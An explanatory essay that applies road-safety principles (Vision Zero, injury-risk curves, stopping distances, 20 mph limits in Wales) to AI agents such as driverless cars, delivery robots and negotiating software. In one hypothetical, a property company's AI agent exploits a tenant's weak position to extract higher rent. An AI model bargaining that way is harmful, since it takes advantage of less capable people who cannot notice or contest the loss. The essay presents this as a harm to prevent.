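# Protecting less capable parties when AI agents share environments with humans

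## Who counts as a less capable party, and what does road safety offer?

AI agents are systems that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step. They now drive cars, carry parcels along pavements and negotiate prices among people and simpler machines, which often suffer more harm when something goes wrong. A less capable party is a person or agent that is less able than the stronger agent to withstand harm, avoid it, or notice and contest it. The label is relative, so a cyclist is the less capable party beside a van but the more capable one beside a toddler. Road safety offers decades of practical experience with such pairings. Since the 1990s, a growing number of countries have used the Safe System approach, which means designing roads and traffic on the assumption that people will make mistakes and keeping crash forces at levels the human body can survive.

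At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car was passing a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and hurried into the road between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at contact as under 6 mph and says that, by the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

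NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo's comparison covers what happened after the girl came into view, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed along that queue. The posted limit there was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

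Pavement robots are much lighter than cars, but they may still be able to knock people over. In an Arizona lawsuit reported in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a parking attendant alleges that a Starship Technologies food delivery robot knocked her to the ground while she was working in a university garage in autumn 2023. A fall caused by a robot of the same weight and speed might only bruise a fit adult but leave an eighty-year-old with brittle bones unable to walk properly again.

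Harm from bargaining is harder to picture than physical injury. For example, a tenant's phone assistant, a free and fairly weak model, might negotiate a new lease with an agent working for a large property company, its principal (the person or firm a software agent acts for). The company's agent can draw on the terms of thousands of earlier leases, and it infers from the tenant's hurried replies that moving out is not an option. The tenant signs with relief and never learns that the rent is 60 dollars a month higher than it would have been after an evenly matched negotiation.

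### Absorbing, avoiding, noticing

How much harm a party can absorb depends on its body or its reserves. A child's body can withstand less force than an adult's, and losing 60 dollars hurts a household without savings more than it hurts a landlord. Avoiding harm takes speed, room or alternatives. A wheelchair user cannot hop back onto the kerb, and a tenant with nowhere else to live cannot walk away from a negotiation. A party also needs to notice harm, either beforehand or afterwards, and be able to object to somebody who will listen. A blind pedestrian may not hear a quiet electric vehicle, and a person with dementia may be unable to describe the next morning how roughly a care robot moved them.

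A person can have some of these capacities and lack others. A retired judge with osteoporosis can withstand little force and moves out of the way slowly, but is alert and can write an effective complaint. A sprinter wearing headphones can withstand more force and move away quickly, but may not notice the danger. The girl in Santa Monica was quick on her feet, but she entered the road so quickly that neither she nor the car had much time to react.

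Broad categories can mislead about who needs protection. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a crosswalk against a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were hurt, and the robot drove off, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Road-safety specialists use the term vulnerable road user for someone in traffic without a protective shell, such as a pedestrian, cyclist, wheelchair user or motorcyclist. Nobody on the bus fitted that description. In a direct collision, the robot would have been the weaker party because it was several tonnes lighter than the bus. The bus would have shielded its passengers from the robot, but it did not protect them from falls inside. Standing passengers had little chance to see the robot coming or brace themselves, and its departure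 made it harder for them to hold anyone to account.

Designers need to know what a party cannot do in a given place, because the right protection depends on it. An agent should use less force around physically fragile parties and give slow ones more time. If a party cannot notice or contest harm, someone else has to keep a record and check it, because the party will not complain. Such harm is also missing from the statistics, so it can easily seem rare.

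### Margin and risk

Margin is the extra distance or time, lower speed or force, or bargaining slack that an agent allows beyond what its task requires. The Waymo car had to get along the street, but it didn't need to go 17 mph to do so, and each mile per hour slower would have been margin. In the lease, margin would be money that the company's agent could have extracted but didn't.

Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm. Suppose a robot knocks over one in every 10,000 people it passes in a corridor, and a bruise has a severity of 1 and a broken hip a severity of 100. If healthy adults get bruises and frail residents get broken hips, the same robot behaviour creates a risk per encounter of 0.0001 for the adults and 0.01 for the residents. Lowering the residents' risk to the adults' level means making their falls a hundred times rarer, a hundred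 times less severe, or some combination of the two.

Lower speed affects both factors, because a slower vehicle is more likely to stop in time and delivers less energy if it doesn't. Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed, so it grows with the square of the speed. This relation underlies the guidance in *Safe System*, from the World Road Association (PIARC). On Waymo's figures, a car of the same weight would have carried more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. Time to brake is valuable for the same reason. Claes Tingvall estimates in the 2023 memoir *Vision Zero* that one second of full braking can in theory cut a car's speed by 36 km/h, which gives about as much protection as seat belts and stronger car bodies have provided together.

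### From Vision Zero to the Safe System

In the 1950s and 1960s, richer countries tried to make roads safer mainly by correcting drivers' mistakes, with limited success. Speed limits, compulsory seat belts and motorways then cut deaths sharply before the decline levelled off, according to *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. Sweden had reached that plateau by the 1980s.

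Tingvall had just become director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration when the responsible minister, Ines Uusmann, visited on 26 January 1995. She asked how many deaths Sweden should adopt as its long-term target, and he said zero. Uusmann had a background in occupational safety, and he reminded her that no employer may trade workers' lives for profit. She wanted to hear more. That evening his director general told him not to expect a long career there if he kept talking about zero.

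The number had an engineering idea behind it. Tingvall says that shortly before the visit he passed a meeting room where a researcher was presenting results on roundabouts. Compared with ordinary junctions, they cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90 per cent, yet had little or no effect on crashes with minor injuries. People still collided, but at speeds and angles that their bodies could withstand inside modern cars. Later, a car aquaplaned into a concrete foundation on the E4 motorway in southern Stockholm, and five young people died. *How dreams can become reality*, a history of the policy by the consultancy ÅF, presents this as the crash that opened his eyes. Tingvall recalls that the regional road director wanted to put an identical foundation back, arguing that leaving it out would amount to admitting blame.

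In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the aim that eventually nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. An interim target was to cut deaths by at least half between 1996 and 2007 (Trafikutskottet, *Trafiksäkerhet m.m.*). The state transport research institute objected that the policy would use society's resources poorly because it refused to weigh safety against other goods. Economists made the same complaint for years, and it describes the policy accurately. In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall and Haworth (1999) told an Australian audience that mobility would depend on safety. A road authority could allow higher speeds once it had built the barriers or separate crossings that made them survivable.

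The Dutch announced their Sustainable Safety programme in 1992, ran demonstration projects in 1995 and began a national start-up programme in 1997, according to *Road Safety Thematic Report* (Aarts, 2023). The principles of Sustainable Safety bear more directly on unequal parties than any other early material. The 2006 version, as PIARC lists it, called for traffic to be matched in speed, direction and mass wherever it moves at medium or high speed, and the 2018 revision added size. A lorry and a cyclist can therefore share a street if the lorry moves very slowly, but otherwise they need separate paths.

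Tingvall moved to Melbourne in 1998, where the chief executive of the state road authority, he writes, "immediately hated the whole idea of Vision Zero", so the authority's traffic safety director, or someone on the director's staff, diplomatically renamed it "Safe System". Tingvall treats the two names as synonyms. Aarts distinguishes them, with good reason, because some governments adopt zero as a slogan but keep telling road users to behave better, which leaves out the substance of the approach. The International Transport Forum did much to spread that substance through reports in 2008 and 2016 and *The Safe System Approach in Action* in 2022, by which time the UN General Assembly had endorsed the approach.

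### Who carries the duty

One of four principles that recur throughout this literature is that people make mistakes, so the system has to accommodate them. The 2022 International Transport Forum study describes driver error as, at best, the last failure in a chain that may include a confusing junction or a badly designed vehicle, and rejects the familiar claim that such error causes 90 per cent of road deaths.

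The human body tolerates only a limited force. Tingvall and Haworth treat injury as a dose-response relation, in which mechanical force is the dose and the response above some threshold is death or lasting damage. Their rule is that no foreseeable accident should exceed that threshold, which they put at roughly 30 km/h for a pedestrian hit by a well-designed car. A designer who minimises risk, calculated as probability times severity, may accept a rare fatal crash in exchange for far fewer minor ones. Under Vision Zero, the designer caps severity and accepts the minor crashes. Tingvall and Haworth acknowledge that a safe intersection may therefore have more accidents than a less safe one.

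Road users share responsibility with the people who build and run the road system. Protection comes in layers, so that if one fails, another still works. The usual image, borrowed from the psychologist James Reason, is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. For example, if a child runs in front of a car, the car's low speed can protect the child. If the car is going too fast, early braking can still help, and if it brakes late, a bonnet that gives way can soften the impact.

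The Swedish formula shares responsibility between designers and road users, but designers always bear the ultimate responsibility for the level of safety in the whole system. Road users must follow the rules. If they fail to because they lack knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if injuries happen anyway, designers must take further steps. Tingvall recalls that this last clause was so contentious that it appeared in the draft on some days and was gone on others. For less capable parties, the important word is "ability". If a nine-year-old darts out between cars, a traditional inquiry could stop at the child's mistake, but the Swedish formula requires the designer to plan for children darting out near a school.

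The duty has remained more moral than legal. *Nollvisionen*, a Swedish study, examines the effort between 1997 and 2009 to make it a formal legal responsibility, which met resistance. In 2023 Tingvall still complained that traffic law bound road users with rules they could not possibly follow but set no comparable rules for the providers, even to protect pedestrians and cyclists. He suggests a statutory duty of care. Using the same approach for AI agents would leave the same gap, because naming a designer as responsible does not give an injured person a legal claim against that designer.

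### How far the comparison reaches

Road safety principles apply directly to machines that move, because a child's body tolerates no more force when software is steering. The International Transport Forum argued in 2018 that automated vehicles would crash too, that road designers should plan for failing machines much as they do for failing humans, and that a road system able to absorb human error can also absorb machine error. Its corporate partners, including Uber and several carmakers, funded that work, though the conclusion is unflattering to them. Responsibility is also divided among fewer parties when driving is automated. The driver, the maker and the road authority share responsibility for an ordinary car, whereas one company may design an automated driving system (hardware and software that does the whole driving task), run the fleet and choose the speed.

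The same physics applies to robots on pavements and in buildings, but the Tallinn case shows that a robot can also cause harm indirectly. The harm there came from another vehicle's reaction to the robot, not from the robot's own energy, so making the robot stop reliably at red lights would have helped more than capping its weight or speed.

The Safe System approach is only an analogy for software agents, and it fails at some important points. Biomechanics provides a threshold for physical injury, but nothing comparable exists for financial loss, because a loss that one household can easily absorb puts another into arrears. Vision Zero also largely disregards minor injuries, which is reasonable when the alternative is death, but a bargaining agent may do nearly all its harm in small amounts, such as 60 dollars on each of a million leases. Overcharging is also harder to notice than a crash,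 because an overpriced lease looks like any other, while a crash leaves witnesses and often a video.

The parties' interests also differ, because no driver gains by hitting a pedestrian, whereas the property company gains exactly what the tenant loses. Any margin the company's agent leaves the tenant therefore reduces the company's own gain. The ban on trading life and health for other benefits doesn't carry over either, since people routinely trade money for other benefits. For ordinary financial harm, probability times severity is probably the better measure, with a cap only where a loss stops being ordinary, as when the new rent forces the tenant out of the flat. Road safety's allocation of duty carries over better than its method of calculating risk, because whoever designs and runs the stronger agent, or the marketplace in which it deals, can still see and change more than the person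 on the other side.

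## How much margin does an unprotected person need, and does providing it save lives?

A car that hits a pedestrian barely slows down, while the pedestrian takes on nearly all of the car's speed in a fraction of a second. If a 1,500 kg car and a 75 kg adult moved off together after the impact, both would travel at 95 per cent of the car's original speed. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by the British charity the Road Safety Foundation, therefore treats the pedestrian's change in velocity as equal to the car's impact speed, and the car's change as close to zero. The changes are more even when two cars collide. If a car doing 40 mph hits the side of an identical stationary one, each changes speed by about 20 mph, and the people inside have a steel shell around them.

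### Why injury rises so steeply

At ordinary town speeds, the risk of serious injury or death for a person hit by a car rises even faster than the car's kinetic energy. A bone breaks when the load on it exceeds its limit, which varies from person to person and with the part of the body struck. Few people are hit hard enough to exceed that limit at 10 km/h, but almost everyone is at 80 km/h. The curve of risk against speed is therefore S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, where the speeds at which people drive through towns fall.

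Researchers fit the S-shaped curve to crash records. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) applies the usual method to a German database of investigated crashes. It records each crash's impact speed v and codes the injury as 0 if slight and 1 if severe or fatal. It then chooses a and b so that the function 1/(1 + e^(av + b)) best fits those codes. On this curve, each extra kilometre per hour multiplies the odds of severe or fatal injury (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by the same factor.

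In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) fitted injury risk curves to 202 American crashes, most of them in Michigan between 2015 and 2022. Each extra kilometre per hour raised the odds of serious injury by about 10 per cent and the odds of death by about 13 per cent. The odds of serious injury are therefore about six times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h, and the odds of death about twelve times as high. A serious injury is one rated at least 3 on a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), such as a broken bone that comes through the skin.

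Their formula for serious injury or death, for a vehicle with a front of average height and leaving out a small term for the pedestrian's sex, is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = −0.460 + 0.091(v − 42.79) + 0.029(age − 42.42),

where v is the impact speed in km/h. The subtracted numbers are the sample's averages. Putting in different speeds and ages gives the figures below. The published coefficients are rounded, so the last digit is soft, and the paper itself puts a 10 per cent risk of death at 50 km/h.

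| Impact speed | Death, age 42 | Serious injury or death, age 30 | Serious injury or death, age 42 | Serious injury or death, age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | under 1% | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| 30 km/h | under 1% | 12% | 16% | 34% |
| 40 km/h | 3% | 25% | 33% | 56% |
| 50 km/h | 8% | 46% | 55% | 76% |
| 60 km/h | 24% | 68% | 75% | 89% |

### Older bodies, taller cars

In this formula, ten more years of age add as much risk as about 3 km/h of extra speed. An older American dataset gives a similar figure. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, analysed 422 people struck between 1994 and 1998 and found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph ran about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph, which works out to roughly 4 km/h per decade of age. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* also found an age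 effect in British police records. Among injured pedestrians, the odds of severe injury were about 3.3 times as high for people over 75 as for children up to five.

The formula gives the speed at which a person of a given age reaches a chosen level of risk. A 30-year-old reaches a 10 per cent risk of serious injury at about 28 km/h and a 75-year-old at about 13 km/h. The second figure is rough, because only a quarter of the 202 crashes happened below 19 km/h. Even so, a speed chosen for the average pedestrian protects older ones much less.

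The shape of the vehicle also affects how badly a person is hurt. Monfort and Mueller measured the height of the bonnet's front edge, which was 75 cm on the median car in their sample and 109 cm on the median pickup. A low edge strikes the legs and tips the person onto the bonnet, while a high one strikes the torso and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 52 per cent with the car and about 90 per cent with the pickup. At 24 km/h, it was 9 per cent with the car and 11 per cent with the pickup. A designer who can't reshape a van's front can therefore remove most of this difference in risk by lowering the van's speed.

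Both American curves exclude children. Tefft left out 126 pedestrians under 15 because only five of them had died, too few to analyse, and Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16 because a child's height changes where the bonnet strikes. British data in the Road Safety Foundation's review suggest that a child is less likely to die than an adult at the same speed, but that advantage probably shrinks in front of a tall vehicle. *Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries* (Robinson, 2025) pooled 24 studies of real crashes. According to BikeRadar's *You are 44% more likely to be fatally injured*, an SUV raised the odds of death compared with an ordinary car by 44 per cent across all ages, 82 per cent for children and 130 per cent for children under ten. *Effect of vehicle size on pedestrian and cyclist fatalities* (Flint, 2025) quotes a later British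 study that also found the strongest effect in children.

### Why the old curves were too high

Many people have seen a poster or chart with much lower pedestrian survival rates. One on a University of Illinois Chicago page about cycling shows 60 per cent of pedestrians surviving at 30 mph and 20 per cent at 40 mph. In the British crashes from 2000 to 2009 that the Road Safety Foundation reviews, 93 per cent survived at 30 mph and 69 per cent at 40 mph.

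Most of the gap comes from which crashes the researchers learned about. Suppose cars hit 1,000 people at 30 mph and 70 of them die. Investigators hear of every death but only one in five survivors, because many survivors just go home. Their data then contain 70 deaths and 186 survivors, so the apparent risk of death is 27 per cent instead of 7. Tefft cites a review of 11 earlier studies in which nine probably had this fault and five relied on data from before 1980, when cars and medical care were different. His own sample had the same fault, since 15.6 per cent of the people in it had died, against 8.3 per cent of comparable pedestrians nationally. He corrected for this by giving each survivor more weight, and Monfort and Mueller did much the same.

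The correction weakens the argument for low speeds based on deaths. A person hit at 50 km/h has an 8 per cent risk of dying, which someone concerned only with deaths might tolerate because cars hit so few people. The main argument for 30 km/h or less is now the risk of serious injury, which is 55 per cent at 50 km/h.

### From survivable speeds to speed limits

Safe System designers turn such curves into a short table that gives a maximum speed for each type of crash possible on a road. The version in PIARC's *Safe System Elements & Application* keeps the numbers that Tingvall and Haworth published in 1999. Two recent expert groups have revised them in opposite directions. The Road Safety Foundation's panel asked what speeds British roads could safely allow with today's vehicles. In *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, Rizzi, Boström and colleagues assumed model year 2030 cars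 that brake automatically and cannot travel too fast for their sensors.

| Crash that the road makes possible | PIARC | Road Safety Foundation | Rizzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and unprotected person | 30 km/h | 20 mph (32 km/h), or 10 mph (16 km/h) near schools and hospitals | 40 km/h with a clear view, otherwise 5–7 km/h |
| Car into the side of a car | 50 km/h | 30 mph (48 km/h) | 60 km/h |
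| Two cars head-on | 70 km/h | 30 mph (48 km/h) | 80 km/h |
| None of these, with barriers | 100 km/h | no figure | 100 km/h or more |

At the familiar speed of 30 km/h, nearly everyone who is hit survives, but many are seriously injured. Most researchers call a speed safe if at most 10 per cent of the people hit at that speed are seriously injured or killed. They chose 10 per cent partly for convenience, because the data are too sparse below it. The Road Safety Foundation lists studies that put this threshold for pedestrians at 20 km/h and at 29 km/h, and Monfort and Mueller put it at 24 km/h. Autoliv, an airbag and seat belt maker whose researchers produced the 29 km/h figure, recommends a limit of 25 km/h where cars meet pedestrians. The Foundation's panel gave round numbers on either side to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence supported.

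Rizzi and colleagues set the acceptable impact speed for a pedestrian at zero, because even a nudge from a car can make someone fall and hit their head on the road. The travel speeds they set therefore depend entirely on whether the car can stop in time.

### Stopping in time

A car's stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time t, the car keeps going at its original speed v and covers a distance vt. Then it brakes. At a constant deceleration a it needs v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed over those seconds is v/2, so it covers v²/2a. The total is

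d = vt + v²/2a.

On a dry road with firm braking of 7 m/s², a driver going 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) with a reaction time of one second travels 8.3 m before braking and 5.0 m while braking, stopping in about 13.3 m. If the same driver is going 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) when a person steps out 13.3 m ahead, the car would travel 13.9 m during the reaction time alone, so it hits the person at full speed.

At 50 km/h, a machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds does better than an ordinary driver. It covers 4.2 m before braking and has 9.1 m left. Braking with deceleration a over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2as, so the car reaches the person at √(13.89² − 2 × 7 × 9.1), which is about 8.1 m/s or 29 km/h. On the curve above, this lowers the average adult's risk of serious injury from 55 per cent to about 15, whereas an ordinary driver doing 30 km/h would stop without hitting the person.

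A reaction time of 0.3 seconds is optimistic for a whole car. Rizzi and colleagues assume about half a second between detection and full braking in 2030 models. With that delay, the car hits at 37 km/h and the risk is about 27 per cent. Human drivers often brake little before a crash. In German crashes that the Road Safety Foundation cites, cars had slowed by only 6 km/h on average before they struck a pedestrian, so its panel assumed that cars hit at their travelling speed.

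### The child behind the van

The formula also works backwards. If the nearest place where a person could appear is d metres ahead, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

With 10 m of clear road, the driver may travel at up to 24 km/h and the machine at up to 36 km/h. With 5 m, the limits are 14 and 23 km/h.

A parked van raises a difficulty, because the child may run out when the car is 10 m short of the van's front end, or 2 m, or level with it. No single distance is the right one to put into the formula. It helps to count time instead. Suppose the car passes 1.5 m from the side of the van, and a child runs out from in front of it at 2.5 m/s. The child comes into view on clearing the van's side and reaches the car's path 0.6 seconds later. A car that can come to rest within 0.6 seconds will be standing still by then, wherever it was when the child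 appeared. Stopping takes t + v/a seconds, so with T for the child's 0.6 seconds the condition is

v ≤ a(T − t).

The machine can stop in time at speeds up to 7 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 2.1 m/s, or 7.6 km/h. A driver with a one-second reaction time cannot stop in time at any speed, because the child is in front of the car before the driver begins to brake. Rizzi and colleagues used a different method and reached almost the same figure, recommending 5 to 7 km/h wherever pedestrians are present and parked cars block the view.

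Few people would drive down a whole street at 7 km/h, so the designer might accept a slow impact in the worst case, such as the 16 km/h that the Road Safety Foundation's panel would allow near a school. The driver must then pass the van at 16 km/h. The machine can pass at about 24 km/h because it slows by nearly 8 km/h before the impact. No injury curve covers a nine-year-old, so nobody knows how safe a 16 km/h impact is for this child.

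Each extra metre between the car and the van gives the machine another 0.4 seconds, which lets it drive 10 km/h faster and still stop for the child. At 2.5 m from the van, it can pass at nearly 18 km/h and stop every time. Where there is no oncoming traffic, an agent can often add margin by moving over and lose hardly any time.

Under this example's assumptions, the Waymo car in Santa Monica, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), could have hit the girl at up to about 12 mph (20 km/h). It hit her at under 6 mph, so she probably either was in view for longer than 0.6 seconds or ran out when the car was well placed to brake.

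### What happened when limits came down

The arithmetic predicts fewer and milder injuries at lower speeds, but in practice this depends on drivers slowing down. Researchers have studied whether they do in 20 mph zones, where humps and narrowings make fast driving unpleasant, and under 20 mph limits, which may consist only of signs.

London's 20 mph zones are the best-known case. Grundy and colleagues (2009) used road casualty data from 1986 to 2006 to compare each zone before and after its introduction. After allowing for the general decline in injuries, they found that casualties in the zones fell by about 42 per cent. The fall was largest among young children, and larger for deaths and serious injuries than for minor ones. Casualties on neighbouring streets also fell, by about 8 per cent, which suggests that the zones did not simply displace traffic and injuries there.

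Speed limits marked only by signs have had less effect. Hunter and colleagues followed Belfast's city-centre limit for three years after 2016. Average speeds dropped by less than 1 mph, and the fall in collisions was too small to distinguish from chance.

Finland lowered speed limits on many urban streets in 2004. On streets that went from 40 to 30 km/h, injury crashes fell by 21 per cent between 1998–2003 and 2005–2009, according to PIARC. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 19 per cent and those that injured people in motor vehicles by 34 per cent. Across all the streets with lowered limits, injury crashes fell by 9 per cent relative to streets where the limit stayed the same. A 2024 review of 40 European cities with 30 km/h limits, by Yannis and Michelaraki, found average falls of 23 per cent in crashes and 37 per cent in deaths. These averages include the effects of anything each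 city failed to control for, and safer cars and a long downward trend would have produced some of the fall anyway.

### Wales since 2023

On 17 September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on streets with lamps and houses from 30 to 20 mph. The length of road with a 20 mph limit went from 870 to about 13,000 km overnight, so counting injuries on those roads alone would show a large rise. The OSR, the UK's statistics regulator, explains that statisticians therefore count injuries on 20 and 30 mph roads together, which lets them compare the same streets before and after the change.

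The most careful comparison so far is Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), from the Welsh parliament's research service. It used four-quarter averages to smooth out the seasons and compared Wales with England and Scotland, where local authorities decide on 20 mph limits street by street. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 22.5 per cent in Wales and 4.7 per cent in England, and rose by 1.5 per cent in Scotland. On other Welsh roads they hardly changed. If collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads in Wales would otherwise have fallen at the English rate, the policy cut them by about 19 per cent.

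Serious injuries are harder to count. In 2023 Dyfed-Powys Police began recording severity from a list of injuries instead of an officer's judgement, and forces that do so classify more injuries as serious. The recorded number of people killed or seriously injured on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 11 per cent over the same period, or by 17.4 per cent after adjusting for the new method.

The party Reform wants to scrap the limit and points to the 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in Wales in 2025 (Peters, 2026, *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*). That total covers every road in Wales, including the 60 mph roads that account for the largest share of serious collisions. But the Welsh Government cites adjusted British figures in which deaths and serious injuries rose by 9 per cent in Wales between 2024 and 2025, against 4 per cent in Great Britain as a whole, so the increase isn't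 only an artefact of recording. On 20 and 30 mph roads, collisions were 2 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024, but still 22 per cent below 2022.

The newest figures show a larger fall in collisions than the policy can explain. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports 299 collisions on these roads from April to June 2026, down 37 per cent from 477 in the same months of 2023. Much of that drop came in the last year, when the default limit did not change. Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* reports that collisions on all Welsh roads were 19 per cent lower than in the same quarter of 2025. Statisticians have also queried South Wales Police's injury records, according to *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* (Peters, 2026). The fall of about a fifth in the first comparison is a safer estimate of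 the policy's effect than 37 per cent.

None of this yet shows directly that the Welsh limit saved lives. Across all roads, 96 people died in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025, and numbers this small vary by chance. The case that it saved lives is strong but indirect, and is based on the injury curves, the fall in collisions and the larger European samples. The Welsh evaluation will publish its final report in 2029.

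A speed limit that planners derive from what a pedestrian can survive appears to benefit people in cars too. About 400 fewer drivers and passengers were hurt on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, the biggest fall for any group of road users, according to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026). The Finnish result had the same pattern. Car occupants make up most casualties, so they have the most to gain in absolute numbers.

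### Bad years, disobedient drivers and lost minutes

Regression to the mean is the most common statistical objection to these studies. Suppose a street averages three injuries a year and has six in a bad year. The council installs speed humps, the next year has three again, and the humps appear to have halved the injuries. The objection partly applies to London, where councils often chose streets with poor records, although one bad year matters less in twenty years of data. It barely applies to Wales, because the new limit covered nearly every qualifying street regardless of its record. The risk in Wales is choosing a comparison quarter that makes the limit look more effective than it was.

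A more practical worry is that drivers break low limits. Three quarters of drivers in England regularly exceed 20 mph limits, according to government research cited in Highways News' *20mph*, and Welsh police issue fines only above 26 mph. But a limit can help even if most people break it a little. Monfort and Mueller report that when Boston lowered its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2017, the share of vehicles travelling above 25 mph fell by only 3 per cent, but the share above 30 mph fell by 9 per cent and the share above 35 mph by 29 per cent. The fastest drivers slowed most, and they were driving at speeds where risk rises most steeply. An operator can set an automated driving system to obey a limit, and so can expect more benefit from a low speed than these studies found among human drivers.

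Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds only a little time to a trip through town. A kilometre takes 72 seconds at a steady 50 km/h and 120 seconds at a steady 30, so a trip with 2 km of slow streets takes at most about a minute and a half longer. The delay is usually shorter because town traffic spends much of its time below either speed. Driving at walking pace adds much more time. Half a kilometre of street lined with parked cars takes one minute at 30 km/h and more than four at 7 km/h. A city that adopted Rizzi and colleagues' rule in full would have to accept those extra minutes or remove the parked cars. Clearing only the last few spaces before each crossing would restore the view where most people step out, and drivers would lose parking spaces instead of time.

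### Separation and automatic braking

Pedestrian bridges and underpasses, which also allow faster traffic, reduce casualty crashes by 85 per cent, according to PIARC. In 2012, Teschke and colleagues used the most persuasive study design for cyclists. They interviewed 690 injured cyclists in Toronto and Vancouver and compared the place where each was hurt with a random point on the same trip. Because this compares each cyclist with themselves, cautious people choosing quiet routes could not distort the result. The injury risk on physically separated tracks was about one ninth of the risk on major streets with parked cars and no cycle lane. Few of the injuries happened on such tracks, so the true ratio could be as low as one fiftieth or as high as a half.

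Separation ends at junctions, where cyclists meet turning lorries. Rizzi and colleagues consider no speed safe when a heavy vehicle runs over a pedestrian or cyclist. They would limit these vehicles to walking pace, even with automatic braking and guards against running people over.

Automatic braking for pedestrians uses a camera or radar to detect a person ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. In a 2022 American study by Jessica Cicchino, cited by Monfort and Mueller, cars with the system had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. A separate study of Subarus found 35 per cent fewer insurance claims for injured pedestrians. Both results could overstate the benefit, because people who pay extra for a safety option may drive more carefully anyway.

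A simulation cited by Monfort and Mueller estimated that high-performing systems could prevent 84 to 87 per cent of pedestrian deaths in the United States, far more than the 27 per cent reduction in crashes that Cicchino found. Deaths and crashes are different measures, and the cars in Cicchino's study had early systems, but the gap is still a reason not to trust a simulated benefit. Cicchino also found no benefit on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or in the dark without street lighting. The result for fast roads follows from the stopping formula. At 80 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 42 m to stop, so its quick reaction does very little to help a person who steps out 15 m ahead.

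A faster reaction can be used to stop sooner or to drive faster. The machine in the stopping example, reacting in 0.3 seconds, needs about 7.5 m to stop from 30 km/h, nearly 6 m less than the human driver. An operator may use that margin to raise the speed to 42 km/h, at which the machine needs the same 13.3 m as the driver did at 30. A pedestrian is then no better off, and is worse off whenever the sensors miss something, because the impact comes at 42 km/h instead of 30. Rizzi and colleagues similarly allow 40 km/h because of automatic braking, though only where the car can see that nobody is close enough to reach its path.

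### Teaching the weaker party to be careful

The alternative to restraining cars is to train pedestrians, as schools have long done by teaching children to cross roads. A 2002 review by Duperrex, Bunn and Roberts found 15 randomised trials of pedestrian training, nearly all of them with children, but none had counted injuries. Several showed that trained children chose better places to cross or looked more carefully, though the effect could fade with time.

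There is better evidence that changing cars and roads prevents injuries than that training children does. When cars slow down, brake by themselves or run in separate lanes, injuries usually fall by 10% to 50%. Studies of training have mostly measured whether children remember the lesson. Any one child is unlikely to be hit, so a trial would need a very large number of children to detect a change in injuries. The lack of proof therefore doesn't show that training fails.

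The hidden-child example gives a better reason for doubt. A fully trained child who forgets once and runs after a ball still has only 0.6 seconds before reaching the car's path. The driver, or whoever wrote the software, set the car's speed and its distance from the van before the child appeared. Training also does least for the people who need the most margin. A toddler can't understand it, a person with dementia may not remember it, and it can't make an eighty-year-old cross faster.

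## Should the weaker party get more margin, or the same as everyone else?

Giving one person extra margin usually takes a little time, room or safety from somebody else. A car that moves out to give a cyclist more space gets closer to oncoming traffic, and a car that waits behind the cyclist delays its passenger. Human drivers make these trade-offs one at a time, often without noticing, whereas a software designer makes them in advance for a whole fleet. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues that the ethics of driving lies mostly in these small choices. A car's position in its lane and the room it leaves a pedestrian each carry a slight risk, and over enough miles any imbalance in the design will lead to actual crashes.

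The main proposals are to minimise total harm, to give everyone the same risk, to protect whoever is worst off, and to weight each person's risk by who created the danger. They lead to different driving even in an ordinary case.

### A cyclist ahead and a car coming the other way

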